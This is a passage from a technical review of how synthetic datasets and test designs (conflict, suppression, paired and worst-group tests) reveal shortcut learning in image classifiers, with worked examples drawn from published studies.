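where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 needs 1.04.

Next, the generator turns the two numbers into an input with 100 values. In the simplest version this is

**x** = αₛ**w**ₛ*z*ₛ + α_c**w**_c*z*_c,

where **w**ₛ and **w**_c are random directions of length one. The factor α is called amplification. If αₛ is 64 times α_c, a change of one unit in the cue moves the input 64 times as far as the same change in the intended feature. Predictivity does not change, because a classifier with suitably scaled weights can still recover both numbers exactly. The other availability setting, called nesting, passes a feature's contribution through a chosen number of random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. Each extra layer makes the feature harder to recover.

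Neither number determines the label perfectly, so even the best classifier may use both. Its weights on the cue and the intended feature are proportional to μₛ − σμ_c and μ_c − σμₛ, respectively. With σ = 0.6 and predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, these expressions equal 0.27 and 0.66. Some reliance on the cue is therefore correct in this design, and Hermann and colleagues count only the reliance beyond that of the best classifier as shortcut bias. In the star and moon images, by contrast, a classifier never needs the cue.

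In the picture version, the cue sets the colour of a circle and the intended feature sets the colour of a square. Both shapes appear at random places on a canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. The availability of each feature is the area its shape covers. The circle's area ranges from 400 to 2,000 pixels, and its colour is equally reliable at every size.

### What different designs can control

Trifeature varies three factors, and a single match probability describes each correlated pair. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) offers finer control. Its generator has an image function, which turns six settings into a picture, and a separate dataset function, which selects the combinations that appear. The factors are position (nine values), hue (six), lightness (four), scale (five), shape (ten) and texture (five), which give 54,000 combinations. Each value covers a range, so "red"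 is any hue from 345 to 15 degrees, and the shape "0" is any zero from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Each experiment uses three values of every factor and ties two of the factors together. Eulig and colleagues call such a tie a shortcut opportunity and the combinations that break it generalisation opportunities. They provide generalisation opportunities in two ways. In the first, every combination appears, but the mismatched ones make up only 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the images. In the second, the training images include a few mismatched combinations and leave out the rest.

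These choices can produce very different cues with the same match probability. In the example below, the digit is the label, and the matching colours are blue for 2, red for 4 and green for 3. The numbers are counts per 18 images.

| Digit | Uneven: blue | Uneven: red | Uneven: green | Even: blue | Even: red | Even: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
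| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In both designs, 12 of the 18 images match, but colour carries 0.92 bits of information about the digit in the uneven design (left) and 0.33 bits in the even one (right). In the uneven design, blue always means 2, while a red or green image is equally likely to be a 3 or a 4. Eulig and colleagues use this uneven pattern and compare it to traffic in which school buses are always yellow but other cars come in many colours. The formula for mutual information holds only when errors are spread evenly, as in the design on the right. A researcher should therefore publish the whole table, since *p* alone does not determine it.

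Many experiments use simpler designs. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reused the stars and moons, with the quadrant as the cue. Decoy-MNIST, which *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes, adds a small grey patch to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the patch matches the digit perfectly in training and is unrelated to it in testing. These datasets are easy to build, and handwriting gives the intended feature some natural variety. The builder controls the patch but has no record of slant or stroke width unless someone measures them.

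Other designs add a known cue to photographs. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories such as cars and birds. The label is the garment, and the cue is a coloured square in the upper left corner, the category of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the label with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Covering the corner removes the square, but the tint is harder to separate from the garment because it also changes the garment's pixels. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) makes a similar comparison on medical images, using either faint noise in every pixel or a small square in a fixed or random place.

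| Design | What the program sets | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature | shape, texture, colour | lit area, which varies with shape |
| DiagViB-6 | six factors and every cell of their table | details of the handwriting |
| Gaussian generator | predictivity, amplification, nesting | nothing, but most versions are not pictures |
| Decoy-MNIST | shade of the patch | details of the handwriting |
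| Cues on photographs | the added cue and, in pasted images, the object | the contents of the photographs |

The designs at the bottom of the table look more like images found in practice, but a researcher using them can be sure of fewer of the correlations.

### Cues that the designer did not intend

Even a complete table covers only the factors, but a network receives pixels, and one setting usually changes several measurable properties of the picture at once. In one of the pairs that Janizek and colleagues drew, the square and the circle are both 60 pixels wide. A network could tell them apart by area (3,600 pixels for the square and about 2,830 for the circle) or by the length of the outline (240 pixels for the square and 188 for the circle).

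Size also affects position. Suppose a generator places shapes at random on a 200 by 200 pixel canvas and keeps each shape wholly inside. The centre of a shape 60 pixels wide must lie between 30 and 170 in each direction, while the centre of a shape 40 pixels wide can lie anywhere between 20 and 180. About 23 per cent of the smaller shapes will have a centre where no larger shape can have one, so position predicts the label even though the designer asked for random placement.

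Colours can differ in brightness too. Janizek and colleagues use a red with channel values of 220, 50 and 50 and a green with 50, 180 and 50. The red is brighter by the plain average of the channels, but the green is brighter by the usual greyscale formula, which gives green more weight, so converting the images to greyscale would not hide the difference. Eulig and colleagues reduce a similar problem by evening out the brightness distribution of their texture images.

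Pasting and erasing can leave traces as well. If a program removes an object by filling in its exact outline, the filled area still has the object's shape. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks on images without the garment, they avoided this by covering it with a circle around its bounding box. A missing pattern can also be a cue, because a network can learn the absence of a pattern as readily as its presence. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) generated artificial signals, some with a square pulse, and recorded the places without a pulse as well as those with one.

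Careful designers still miss such cues. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) drew line figures to test whether a network could tell a closed outline from an open one. They expected the task to require following the line around the image. To make the two classes similar, they put a main outline of three to nine straight segments in every image and added open lines of one or two segments as distractors. A network pretrained on photographs and then trained on these images reached 99.95 per cent accuracy.

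They then trained BagNet-33, which uses windows of only 33 by 33 pixels, and it still reached close to 90 per cent. A map of the windows that influenced its answers revealed the cue it used, a loose end on a short segment. The distractors had only long segments, so such an end had to belong to an open main outline. Nobody had set this cue as a factor, so it would not have appeared in any table of the settings.

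### Auditing the images before training

An audit should start with the stored settings. The researcher counts the finished images in each cell of the table and compares the counts with the plan, which would catch a mistake like the extra halving. The researcher should check pairs of factors as well as single ones, because a cue can lie in a combination, as with row and column in the star and moon images.

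A short program can measure each image's lit area, outline length, average brightness and distance from the object to the nearest border. The researcher then finds the threshold on each measurement that best separates the labels. For the 60-pixel square and circle, any area threshold between 2,830 and 3,600 pixels gives 100 per cent accuracy, so area is a perfect cue.

To remove the difference in area, the generator can draw an area *A* from the same range for both shapes and then compute the width, which is √*A* for a square and 2√(*A*/π) for a circle. Area then carries no information about shape, but outline length still does, because a circle has a shorter outline than a square of equal area. If the square's width varies evenly from 40 to 80 pixels, the best threshold on outline length identifies the shape correctly about 61 per cent of the time. A square and a circle can never match in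 both area and outline length, but a wide range of sizes makes each measurement a poor guide to shape by itself. The generator can also remove the difference in position by choosing the centres of both shapes from the region where the largest shape fits.

Measurements reveal only the cues that someone thought to measure. Deliberately limited models can reveal others, as BagNet-33 did. Each of these models receives too little information to use the intended feature fully, so a high score suggests that the images contain another cue that predicts the label.

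| Limited model | Information it receives | Cues it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a histogram of pixel values | how many pixels have each value | area, brightness, colour |
| Classifier on a thumbnail of 8 by 8 pixels | coarse layout | position, size |
| Network with small windows | local detail | line ends, texture, drawing artefacts |
| Classifier on images with the object covered | background and border | background, traces of pasting |

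These models are best run first on images from a balanced table, where the planned cue carries no information about the label. Any score clearly above chance then comes from the rendering. With two labels and 2,000 test images, chance produces a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so a score of 54 per cent is unlikely to arise by chance. On the confounded training table, a model that sees only the cue should score close to *p*. A much lower score would mean the cue is hard to extract or the program drew it wrongly.

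A high score isn't always a fault. A small window can contain the corner of a square, which is part of its shape, so the designer has to decide whether recognising a corner counts as using the intended feature. Funke and colleagues decided that it did not for closed outlines, because they wanted to test whether a classifier used the whole figure.

Testing a limited model also cannot show which cue a full network uses. When Funke and colleagues gave some distractors short segments, BagNet-33 failed but the larger network still did well, so the larger network did not depend heavily on the loose ends. It also did not appear to have learned closure as people understand it, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width. A low score from a limited model excludes only the rules that model could have learned.

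Sometimes the only remedy is to give up a design. Holzapfel and colleagues considered signals with multiple channels, only some of which would contain the frequencies that determined the label. They kept that dataset to a single channel because they decided that a network would too easily learn local shapes left over from the background signal.

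## Test images that separate one rule from another, and the scores they give

Researchers use five main kinds of test on a network trained with confounded images, and each combines the intended feature and the shortcut cue differently. If they work out beforehand what each decision rule would score, they can see which rules the network's results exclude.

### The kinds of test

A matched test keeps the correlation between cue and label found in the training images, so it shows only whether the network learned anything that carries over to new images. A randomised test removes that correlation, and a conflict test pairs the cue with the wrong label in every image.

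A suppression test removes one of the two features, for example by drawing every star and moon in grey when colour was the cue. Position cannot be removed this way, because every shape has to be somewhere. A paired test uses pairs of images that differ in one factor and records whether the classifier's answer changes.

A randomised test is a mixture of matching and conflicting images. Let *A*ₘ be a classifier's accuracy on images where the cue points to the correct label and *A*꜀ its accuracy on images where it does not. At match probability *p*, the overall accuracy is

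*A*(*p*) = *p* · *A*ₘ + (1 − *p*) · *A*꜀.

A randomised test with two labels has *p* = 0.5, so good results on the matching half of the images can hide much of a failure on the conflicting half. With ten labels, *p* is 0.1 and nine in ten images conflict.

The choice of test images can affect whether a test reveals a shortcut. Müller and Berens trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using training images in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time. Their score was the probability that a network rates a random positive image above a random negative one, so 50 per cent is chance. An ordinary network scored 79 per cent on both the dataset's standard test images and a balanced test, in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated. It scored 46 per cent on a test in which 95 per cent of the images reversed the training correlation. Comparing only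 the standard and balanced scores would not have revealed the shortcut.

### What the star and moon scores exclude

The table gives the expected accuracy, in per cent, of four rules for the stars and moons. Guessing means giving answers that don't depend on the image.

| Rule | Matched | Position randomised | Position in conflict | Areas equalised, position randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
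| Pixel count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Shape | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each rule has a different pair of scores on the conflict test and the equal-area test, so the two tests together separate all four rules, which no single test does.

Geirhos and colleagues tested only with new matched images and images with shapes in random positions. The fully connected network did very well on the matched images, though the paper gives no figure, so it was not guessing everywhere. It scored 51.0 per cent on 2,000 images with random positions. Guessing would produce 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so this score fits both the position rule and guessing whenever a shape appeared in an unfamiliar place.

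If every test shape lay within one quarter of the canvas, the overall score would be enough to tell whether the network could classify shapes only in familiar quarters. About half the images would show a shape in a familiar quarter, so a network that classified those correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 75 per cent, far above 51.0.

But the test shapes can appear anywhere, so many of them cross the lines between quarters. For a shape 60 pixels wide, only about a third of the possible placements lie wholly inside one quarter, and half of those are familiar. A classifier that was right on the familiar images and guessed on the rest would score about 58 per cent, which is still too high to match the published score. With a shape 80 pixels wide, it would score about 53 per cent, which is within two standard deviations of the published score. The appendix does not state the shapes'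 size, so the overall score alone cannot rule out this explanation.

Splitting the test results by shape and quarter would distinguish the position rule from guessing on unfamiliar images. If the network used the position rule, it would get nearly every star right in the top right and bottom left, and nearly every star wrong in the other two quarters. If it were guessing, it would get about half of the stars right in those other quarters. The split needs no new images, because the generator records where it placed each shape.

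The convolutional network scored 100 per cent, so it was not guessing or relying on position. It could still have been counting pixels, because the stars in the test were still larger than the moons. If the shapes were resized to have equal areas, a network that counted pixels would score 50 per cent. But a network that recognises shapes only at their training size might also score near 50.

Swapping the areas, so that moons are larger than stars, would remove that ambiguity. A pixel counter would then score 0 per cent, and a network that could no longer recognise the shapes would score about 50. Even a perfect score would not show whether the network recognised a shape by its whole outline or by one feature, such as the sharp tip of a star. Separating these would take another test.

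### Conflict accuracy, cue choice and the worst group

On conflict images, a classifier can be right, follow the cue or do neither. Park and colleagues therefore report two scores. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and a cue pointing to the label *t*, these are

conflict accuracy = P[*f*(*x*) = *y*]

cue-choice rate = P[*f*(*x*) = *t*].

With two labels, conflict accuracy and the cue-choice rate always add up to 1, so either one is enough. With more labels, a low conflict accuracy does not by itself show that the classifier followed the cue. In one ten-label experiment by Park and colleagues, conflict accuracy was 0.056 and the cue-choice rate was 0.773. The remaining 17 per cent of answers matched neither the object nor the texture.

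Park and colleagues also compute a shortcut score by adding the conflict error rate, the cue-choice rate and a measure of how far the classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy. They do not base their conclusions on this score because its parts overlap. With two labels, the error rate and the cue-choice rate are equal, so the score counts every mistake twice.

A cue-choice rate requires a cue that points to a single label, which not every design provides. In the uneven design by Eulig and colleagues, the test images show combinations missing from training, such as a blue 4 or a red 2. Blue points to 2, but red points equally to 3 and 4, so a classifier that follows color could label a red 2 as either one.

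Worst-group accuracy looks for the combination of label and cue on which the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over all *a*, *b* of P[*f*(*x*) = *a* | *y* = *a*, *t* = *b*].

If colour matches shape in 95 per cent of the images, a classifier that uses only colour scores 95 per cent overall but has a worst-group accuracy of 0. Worst-group accuracy can also show a failure that conflict accuracy doesn't show. A classifier that answers "star" on every conflict image has a conflict accuracy of 50 per cent, the same as guessing, but its worst-group accuracy is 0 because it gets every conflict moon wrong.

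The lowest group accuracy is sensitive to chance when groups are small. If the true accuracy is 90 per cent in each of four groups and the test has 50 images per group, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 86 per cent. A generator can fix this by making more images of the rare combinations.

### Changing one factor at a time

To make a pair, the program draws an image twice from the same settings and random seed, with only one factor changed. If *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ′ are the two images of pair *i*, the effect of that factor on the answers is the flip rate,

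*F* = (1/*n*) · (number of pairs in which *f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ′)).

Moving a star from the top right quarter to the top left always changes the position rule's answer and never changes the pixel-count or shape rule's answer. Replacing the star with a moon in the same place changes both the pixel-count and shape rules' answers, unless the moon has the same area as the star, in which case only the shape rule's answer changes. These predictions hold only if the program changes a single property, so the choice of moon matters.

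The flip rate can measure a network's dependence on a factor even when the images are unlabeled, because it doesn't use correct answers. This also means it can't show whether the network's answers are right, so it needs to be read with accuracy. A network that gives the same answer to every image has a flip rate of 0 for every factor, but that does not make it robust.

A factor can also affect a network without changing its answer. Suppose a network answers "star" when a total is above zero, and moving a star lowers the total from 5 to 1. This pair doesn't add to the flip rate, even though the network is now much closer to answering "moon". Recording the average change in the total as well would show the effect.

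### Reliance compared with the best possible classifier

The scores described so far count every use of the cue as a mistake. They do not suit the Gaussian generator by Hermann and colleagues, because even the best classifier there may use both the cue's number, *z*ₛ, and the intended feature's number, *z*꜀.

Suppose the sign of *z*ₛ gives the correct label 85 per cent of the time and the sign of *z*꜀ 90 per cent. A classifier that ignores the cue can reach an accuracy of 90 per cent. If the two numbers vary independently among examples with the same label, a classifier that combines them can reach 95.0 per cent. With the covariance of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues used, it can reach at most 90.7 per cent.

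In that setting, if *z*꜀ is 0.1 and *z*ₛ is −2, the best classifier's weights of 0.66 and 0.27 give a sum of 0.07 − 0.54, which is negative. The best answer follows the cue because the cue is strong and the intended feature is close to zero. A conflict test would count some of these answers as failures even though no classifier could do better with the same information.

Hermann and colleagues first measure how far a classifier's answers agree with each feature. They use *n* = 900 probe points, which form an even grid over the possible values of the two numbers. If *ŷ*ᵢ is the classifier's answer at point *i*, its reliance on the cue is

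reliance = (2/*n*) · ( |Σ *ŷ*ᵢ sign(*z*ₛ,ᵢ)| − |Σ *ŷ*ᵢ sign(*z*꜀,ᵢ)| ).

The paper gives the range of this measure as −1 to +1, which is correct if the classifier's answers are coded as 0 and 1. The paper's labels are −1 and +1, and coding the answers that way would double the range. A classifier that uses only the cue answers 1 at the 450 points where *z*ₛ is positive. The sum for the cue is then 450 and the sum for the intended feature is 0, so reliance is +1. Reliance is −1 for a classifier that uses only the intended feature and 0 for one that uses both equally.

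The shortcut bias is then

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best classifier.

Hermann and colleagues find the best classifier with linear discriminant analysis, which gives the optimal boundary for this kind of Gaussian data. In the example above, the best classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0 and a bias of 0.67. A network that used only the cue would have a bias of 1.67, which is outside the range of −1 to +1 that Hermann and colleagues also give for the bias. In the stars and moons example, the best classifier ignores position and has a reliance of −1.

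Reliance is 0 both for a classifier that uses the two features equally, where each of the two terms is 0.5, and for one that gives the same answer everywhere, where each term is 0. A researcher should therefore publish the two terms as well as their difference. Because the score uses absolute values, a classifier that reverses the cue, answering 1 wherever *z*ₛ is negative, gets the same score as one that follows it.

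### Why forced conflict can mislead

A conflict test shows which of two features a network follows when they disagree, but not whether it also learned the other one. Suppose a network adds 3 to a score for the usual colour of a star and subtracts 3 for that of a moon, then adds 2 for a star's shape and subtracts 2 for a moon's. It answers "star" if the total is positive. When colour and shape conflict, the network always follows colour. But when the shapes are grey, colour adds nothing to the score, and the network classifies every image correctly by shape.

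The next table compares this network with three others, in percentages. The columns give accuracy, except the last, which gives the cue-choice rate because its test images are coloured discs. These are neither stars nor moons, so they have no correct label.

| What the network uses | Matched | Colour in conflict | Grey shapes | Coloured discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
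| Both, with more weight on colour | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both, with more weight on shape | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shape only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The conflict test divides these networks into two pairs, but only the two suppression tests distinguish the networks within each pair. Park and colleagues added suppression tests for this reason, and found such a difference in photographs with an added texture. They trained classifiers on ten labels with a texture that matched the label perfectly. The classifiers were right on 11 per cent of the conflict images, about chance, and on 36 per cent of the images without the texture.

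In the best-known conflict test, from 2018, an image-editing network redraws a photographed object in the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The usual score is the shape bias, *n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ), where *n*ₛ counts the answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ those that match the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that this ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either feature. A network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures scores 0.8, the same as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent.

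The set of permitted answers also affects the result. The conflict test considers only a few broad categories, although the networks learned a thousand. When Kim and colleagues allowed all thousand, convolutional networks matched the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent, and about three quarters of their answers matched neither. With only the broad categories, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Calculated from these averages, shape matches as a share of all shape and texture matches rise from 16 to 40 per cent for the same networks and images.

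The two features may not be equally visible either. People agreed much less about the textures in these images than about the shapes, and Kim and colleagues found that traces of the original shape often remained in the texture. They instead show shapes and textures in separate images and score the network on each feature by the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all labels. A network that always ranks the correct label second scores 0.5. Because the scores are separate, a high score for one feature cannot come from a failure on the other.

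Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture more of the image than shape. They distinguish a network's preference in a conflict from its reliance on a feature, which they measure as

retained accuracy = accuracy with the feature suppressed / accuracy on the original images.

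Smoothing the photographs reduced their texture, while cutting them into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted local shape. A standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network that had been classed as biased towards texture on the conflict test, kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28 per cent after shuffling.

Suppression tests also have weaknesses. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, so the network may have relied on texture more than the 80 per cent figure suggests. Shuffling creates straight edges between the pieces, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. A generator can remove a texture completely by drawing a flat colour, but the result may be unlike the images the network was trained on. Including some flat-coloured images of every label in training would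 avoid this, but those training examples would lack the cue being tested.

A suppression test can also underestimate reliance on a feature when another feature duplicates it. The two networks in the table that use both colour and shape are still 100 per cent accurate on grey shapes, although colour contributes to every total on coloured images. The paired test detects this reliance on colour because changing the colour changes the total.

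### Features that a network contains but does not use

All of these tests measure only a network's answers. Researchers can also examine its activations, the values its units compute for an image. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as colour, from the activations of a frozen network. A property is decodable if the probe predicts it well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of such methods, explains that decodability shows that the information is present but not that the network depends on it.

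Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network with random weights. They also trained networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros that contained an easy feature and a difficult one. To measure how much a network used each feature, they tested it on strings in which the other feature carried no information about the label. They trained separate probes to decode the features. The easy feature remained fairly decodable even when it did not predict the label, but the difficult feature was reliably decodable only when the network used it.

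Müller and Berens found a similar gap with handwritten digits, where line thickness was the cue. Their network computed two numbers from each image for the digit task and passed them to a final linear layer. With one training method, a probe could recover thickness from these two numbers with 98 per cent accuracy, yet the network scored 97 per cent on the test that reversed the training correlation. Both results are possible because a linear layer with two possible answers responds to only one direction in the plane these two numbers define, so thickness can vary along the other direction without affecting the answer.

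Researchers can test whether a network uses certain activations by changing them and checking whether its answer changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) did this with a vision transformer that counted black squares and rectangles in generated images. The network has a set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, and another token from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang made pairs of images that differed by one object, such as an image with two objects and an image with one. They then copied a token from the network's processing of one image into its processing of the other.

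In the middle layers, copying the token of an object that appeared in both images could change the answer from one to two, even though a probe was poor at predicting the count from such tokens. In the final layers, a probe could predict the count from the object tokens with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but copying them had no effect on the answer. Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 image pairs, all with the same trained network. They tentatively suggest that the final layers no longer pass information from the object tokens to the token that produces the answer.

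## Which cue wins when several fit the labels

When several cues fit the training labels equally well, a neural network usually relies on the one that is easiest to extract from the pixels. It may do so even when a harder cue is more reliable. Which cue is easiest depends on how the program draws the images, so colour, shape and texture have no fixed ranking. Training images in which the easy cue contradicts the label can stop the network from relying on it, but that reliance can quickly return if later training includes few or no such images.

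### Cues that are equally reliable

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images with four cues that each predicted the label perfectly. They added colour to dSprites, a collection of small drawn shapes on a black background, and matched each of three labels with one shape, one size, one orientation and one colour, while position varied freely. They then tested the networks on all 81 combinations of the four factors and counted how often the answers matched the label indicated by each factor. A network that uses only colour scores 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent for each other factor, because each other factor indicates the same label as colour in a third of the combinations.

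Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network called ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, ten times each with different starting weights. Colour was by far the strongest cue in all three, with scores near 100 per cent. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3 per cent for every other cue, while ResNet-20 also responded somewhat to size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out, size became the strongest cue.

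A repeat of the experiment used photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all matched the label. All three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Together, these cues could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on matched photographs, which suggests that the photographs also contained an unlabelled cue.

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar order when they trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on their Trifeature images. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, shape was easier to decode. The other feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label. This experiment measured what the networks represented and did not include images in which the features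 conflicted, so the evidence that networks also classify by colour comes from Scimeca and colleagues.

Eulig and colleagues tested every pairing of their six factors. For each pair, they trained a ResNet-18 to predict one factor on images where the other matched it perfectly, then tested it on images where the two no longer matched. When the network was trained to predict shape and hue was the matching factor, its test accuracy was 0 per cent. The network used position as a shortcut for every other factor but never used texture as one.

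Eulig and colleagues tested pairs of factors with each factor in turn as the intended feature, and for most pairs the two accuracies added up to about 100 per cent. Much of this follows from the design. If each digit always has its own colour, labelling the images by digit or by colour gives the same training set, so the network learns the same rule either way. The sum still shows that nearly every answer followed one of the two factors, although a third label was available.

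Eulig and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which averages its final maps over the whole image, as the star and moon network did, but is much deeper. Their layout was simpler than the diagonal one, with a single position for each digit, and the network learned position instead of shape.

### Measuring how easy a cue is

The claim that networks use the easiest cue is circular unless researchers can measure ease separately from which cue the network ends up using. Hermann and Lampinen did this by decoding the features from untrained networks. Colour was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture, and the order was the same after training.

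Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue, training versions of ResNet-20 with different numbers of channels on one cue at a time. They counted a cue as learned when the network labelled more than 99 per cent of the training images correctly. Colour required about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not learn orientation. This is also the order in which ResNet-20 relied on the cues.

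In another experiment, the researchers took networks that relied on one cue, shifted the weights by a random amount and retrained them on images with all four perfect cues. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts. The others increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew, and those that had relied on orientation switched after the smallest shifts. Networks that had relied on shape withstood larger shifts than those that had relied on size, although shape needed a larger network. Both measures therefore rank colour as the easiest cue and orientation as the hardest, but they rank shape and size differently.

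A cue's advantage can also shrink during training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studied a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits with an added colour or patch. By the paper's measure of availability, the added cue was easier to extract than the digit. The network's answers matched the cue better than the digit only early in training, and it later learned part of the digit as well. The result of a conflict test can therefore depend on when training stops.

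### When the easier cue is less reliable

Hermann and Lampinen used their strings of ones and zeros to test whether an easy feature could win against a more reliable one. A weighted sum of the first half of each string was enough to extract the easy feature. The difficult feature, in the second half, required an exclusive-or, like the corner rule written in coordinates. They kept the difficult feature matched to the label in 90 per cent of the strings and varied the easy feature's reliability from 50 to 100 per cent. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 strings, with five runs per setting.

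The network relied on the difficult feature when the easy one was a poor guide, so it could learn the difficult feature. But when the easy feature was right 80 per cent of the time, the network already relied on it more, even though using the easy feature alone produces twice as many errors as using the difficult one alone.

Hermann and colleagues used their Gaussian generator to vary reliability and ease separately. The intended feature was right 90 per cent of the time, and the network had eight layers of 128 units. When the cue was equally reliable, the network relied more on whichever feature was amplified more, meaning the one that moved the input values further. If the cue was amplified enough, the network showed a shortcut bias (it relied on the cue more than the best possible classifier would) even when the cue was less reliable than the intended feature.

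Networks with more layers had a larger bias when Hermann and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the same data. They set the cue's reliability to 85 per cent and its amplification to 64 times that of the intended feature.

Networks whose units applied a nonlinear function also had a larger bias than networks whose units only computed weighted sums, when the features were equally reliable and the cue was amplified 32 times. One nonlinear layer was enough to produce a bias, both with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and with tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. Hiding the intended feature behind more random nonlinear layers also increased reliance on the cue, although Hermann and colleagues ran that experiment only three times per setting.

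Hermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the picture version, in which a circle's colour was the cue and a square's colour was the intended feature. When the two colours were equally reliable, the network's bias towards the circle's colour grew as the circle became larger. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even if it was less reliable than the square's.

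The objects in this experiment were small. A circle of 1,600 pixels is about 45 pixels wide and covers 3 per cent of the canvas. The circle was always the cue, so its shape could have contributed to the bias, but the shape stayed the same while the bias grew with the area. A designer who wants to compare two features fairly should therefore give them equal areas, or repeat the experiment with the sizes swapped.

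### How many counterexamples are enough

Park and colleagues measured the effect of making a texture cue more reliable. They used handwritten digits drawn in textured strokes and CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with a texture, both with ten labels. In some experiments they kept a network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs. In others they trained all the weights of a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. The table gives conflict accuracy ("correct") and the cue-choice rate ("texture"), in per cent, averaged over the networks.

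| Match probability | Digits, fixed weights: correct | Digits, fixed weights: texture | Photographs, fixed weights: correct | Photographs, fixed weights: texture | Photographs, all weights trained: correct | Photographs, all weights trained: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58.9 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 30.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.25 | 56.8 | 9.0 | 55.2 | 9.9 | 24.3 | 29.0 |
| 0.50 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 55.8 |
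| 0.75 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 8.8 | 74.7 |
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 97.5 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

With fixed weights, accuracy fell most near the top of the match-probability range. For the digits, it fell by 21 points as the match probability rose from 0.10 to 0.75, and by another 38 points when no counterexamples remained. Networks with all weights trained switched to the texture at much lower match probabilities. At 0.50, more than half of their answers followed the texture.

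Accuracy on matched images rose as accuracy on conflict images fell. For the digits, matched accuracy rose from 61.7 per cent at a match probability of 0.10 to 98.7 per cent at 1.00. Park and colleagues say their matched test preserves the training correlation, but this cannot be true at every setting. At a match probability of 0.50, matched accuracy was 86.1 per cent and conflict accuracy was 50.5 per cent. If the test had preserved the correlation, half of its images would have been conflict images, and accuracy on the other half would have been 122 per cent, which is impossible. The texture must therefore have matched the label in far more than half of the test images.

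Degrading the images did not have the same effect as adding counterexamples. When Park and colleagues degraded the digit images but kept the texture matched to every label, conflict accuracy was only 3.8 per cent. With photographs, they compared two classifiers built on the same vision transformer, one trained on clear images with a match probability of 0.50 and the other on degraded images in which the cue always matched the label. Both scored about 89 per cent on matched images, but on conflict images the first scored 72.5 per cent and the second 3.7 per cent.

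Eulig and colleagues needed a much smaller share of counterexamples. When 5 per cent of the training images (about 2,200 of 43,740) broke the match between shape and hue, ResNet-18's accuracy on the rare combinations rose from 0 to 98 per cent. With 10 per cent or more, texture was the only intended feature still vulnerable to shortcuts.

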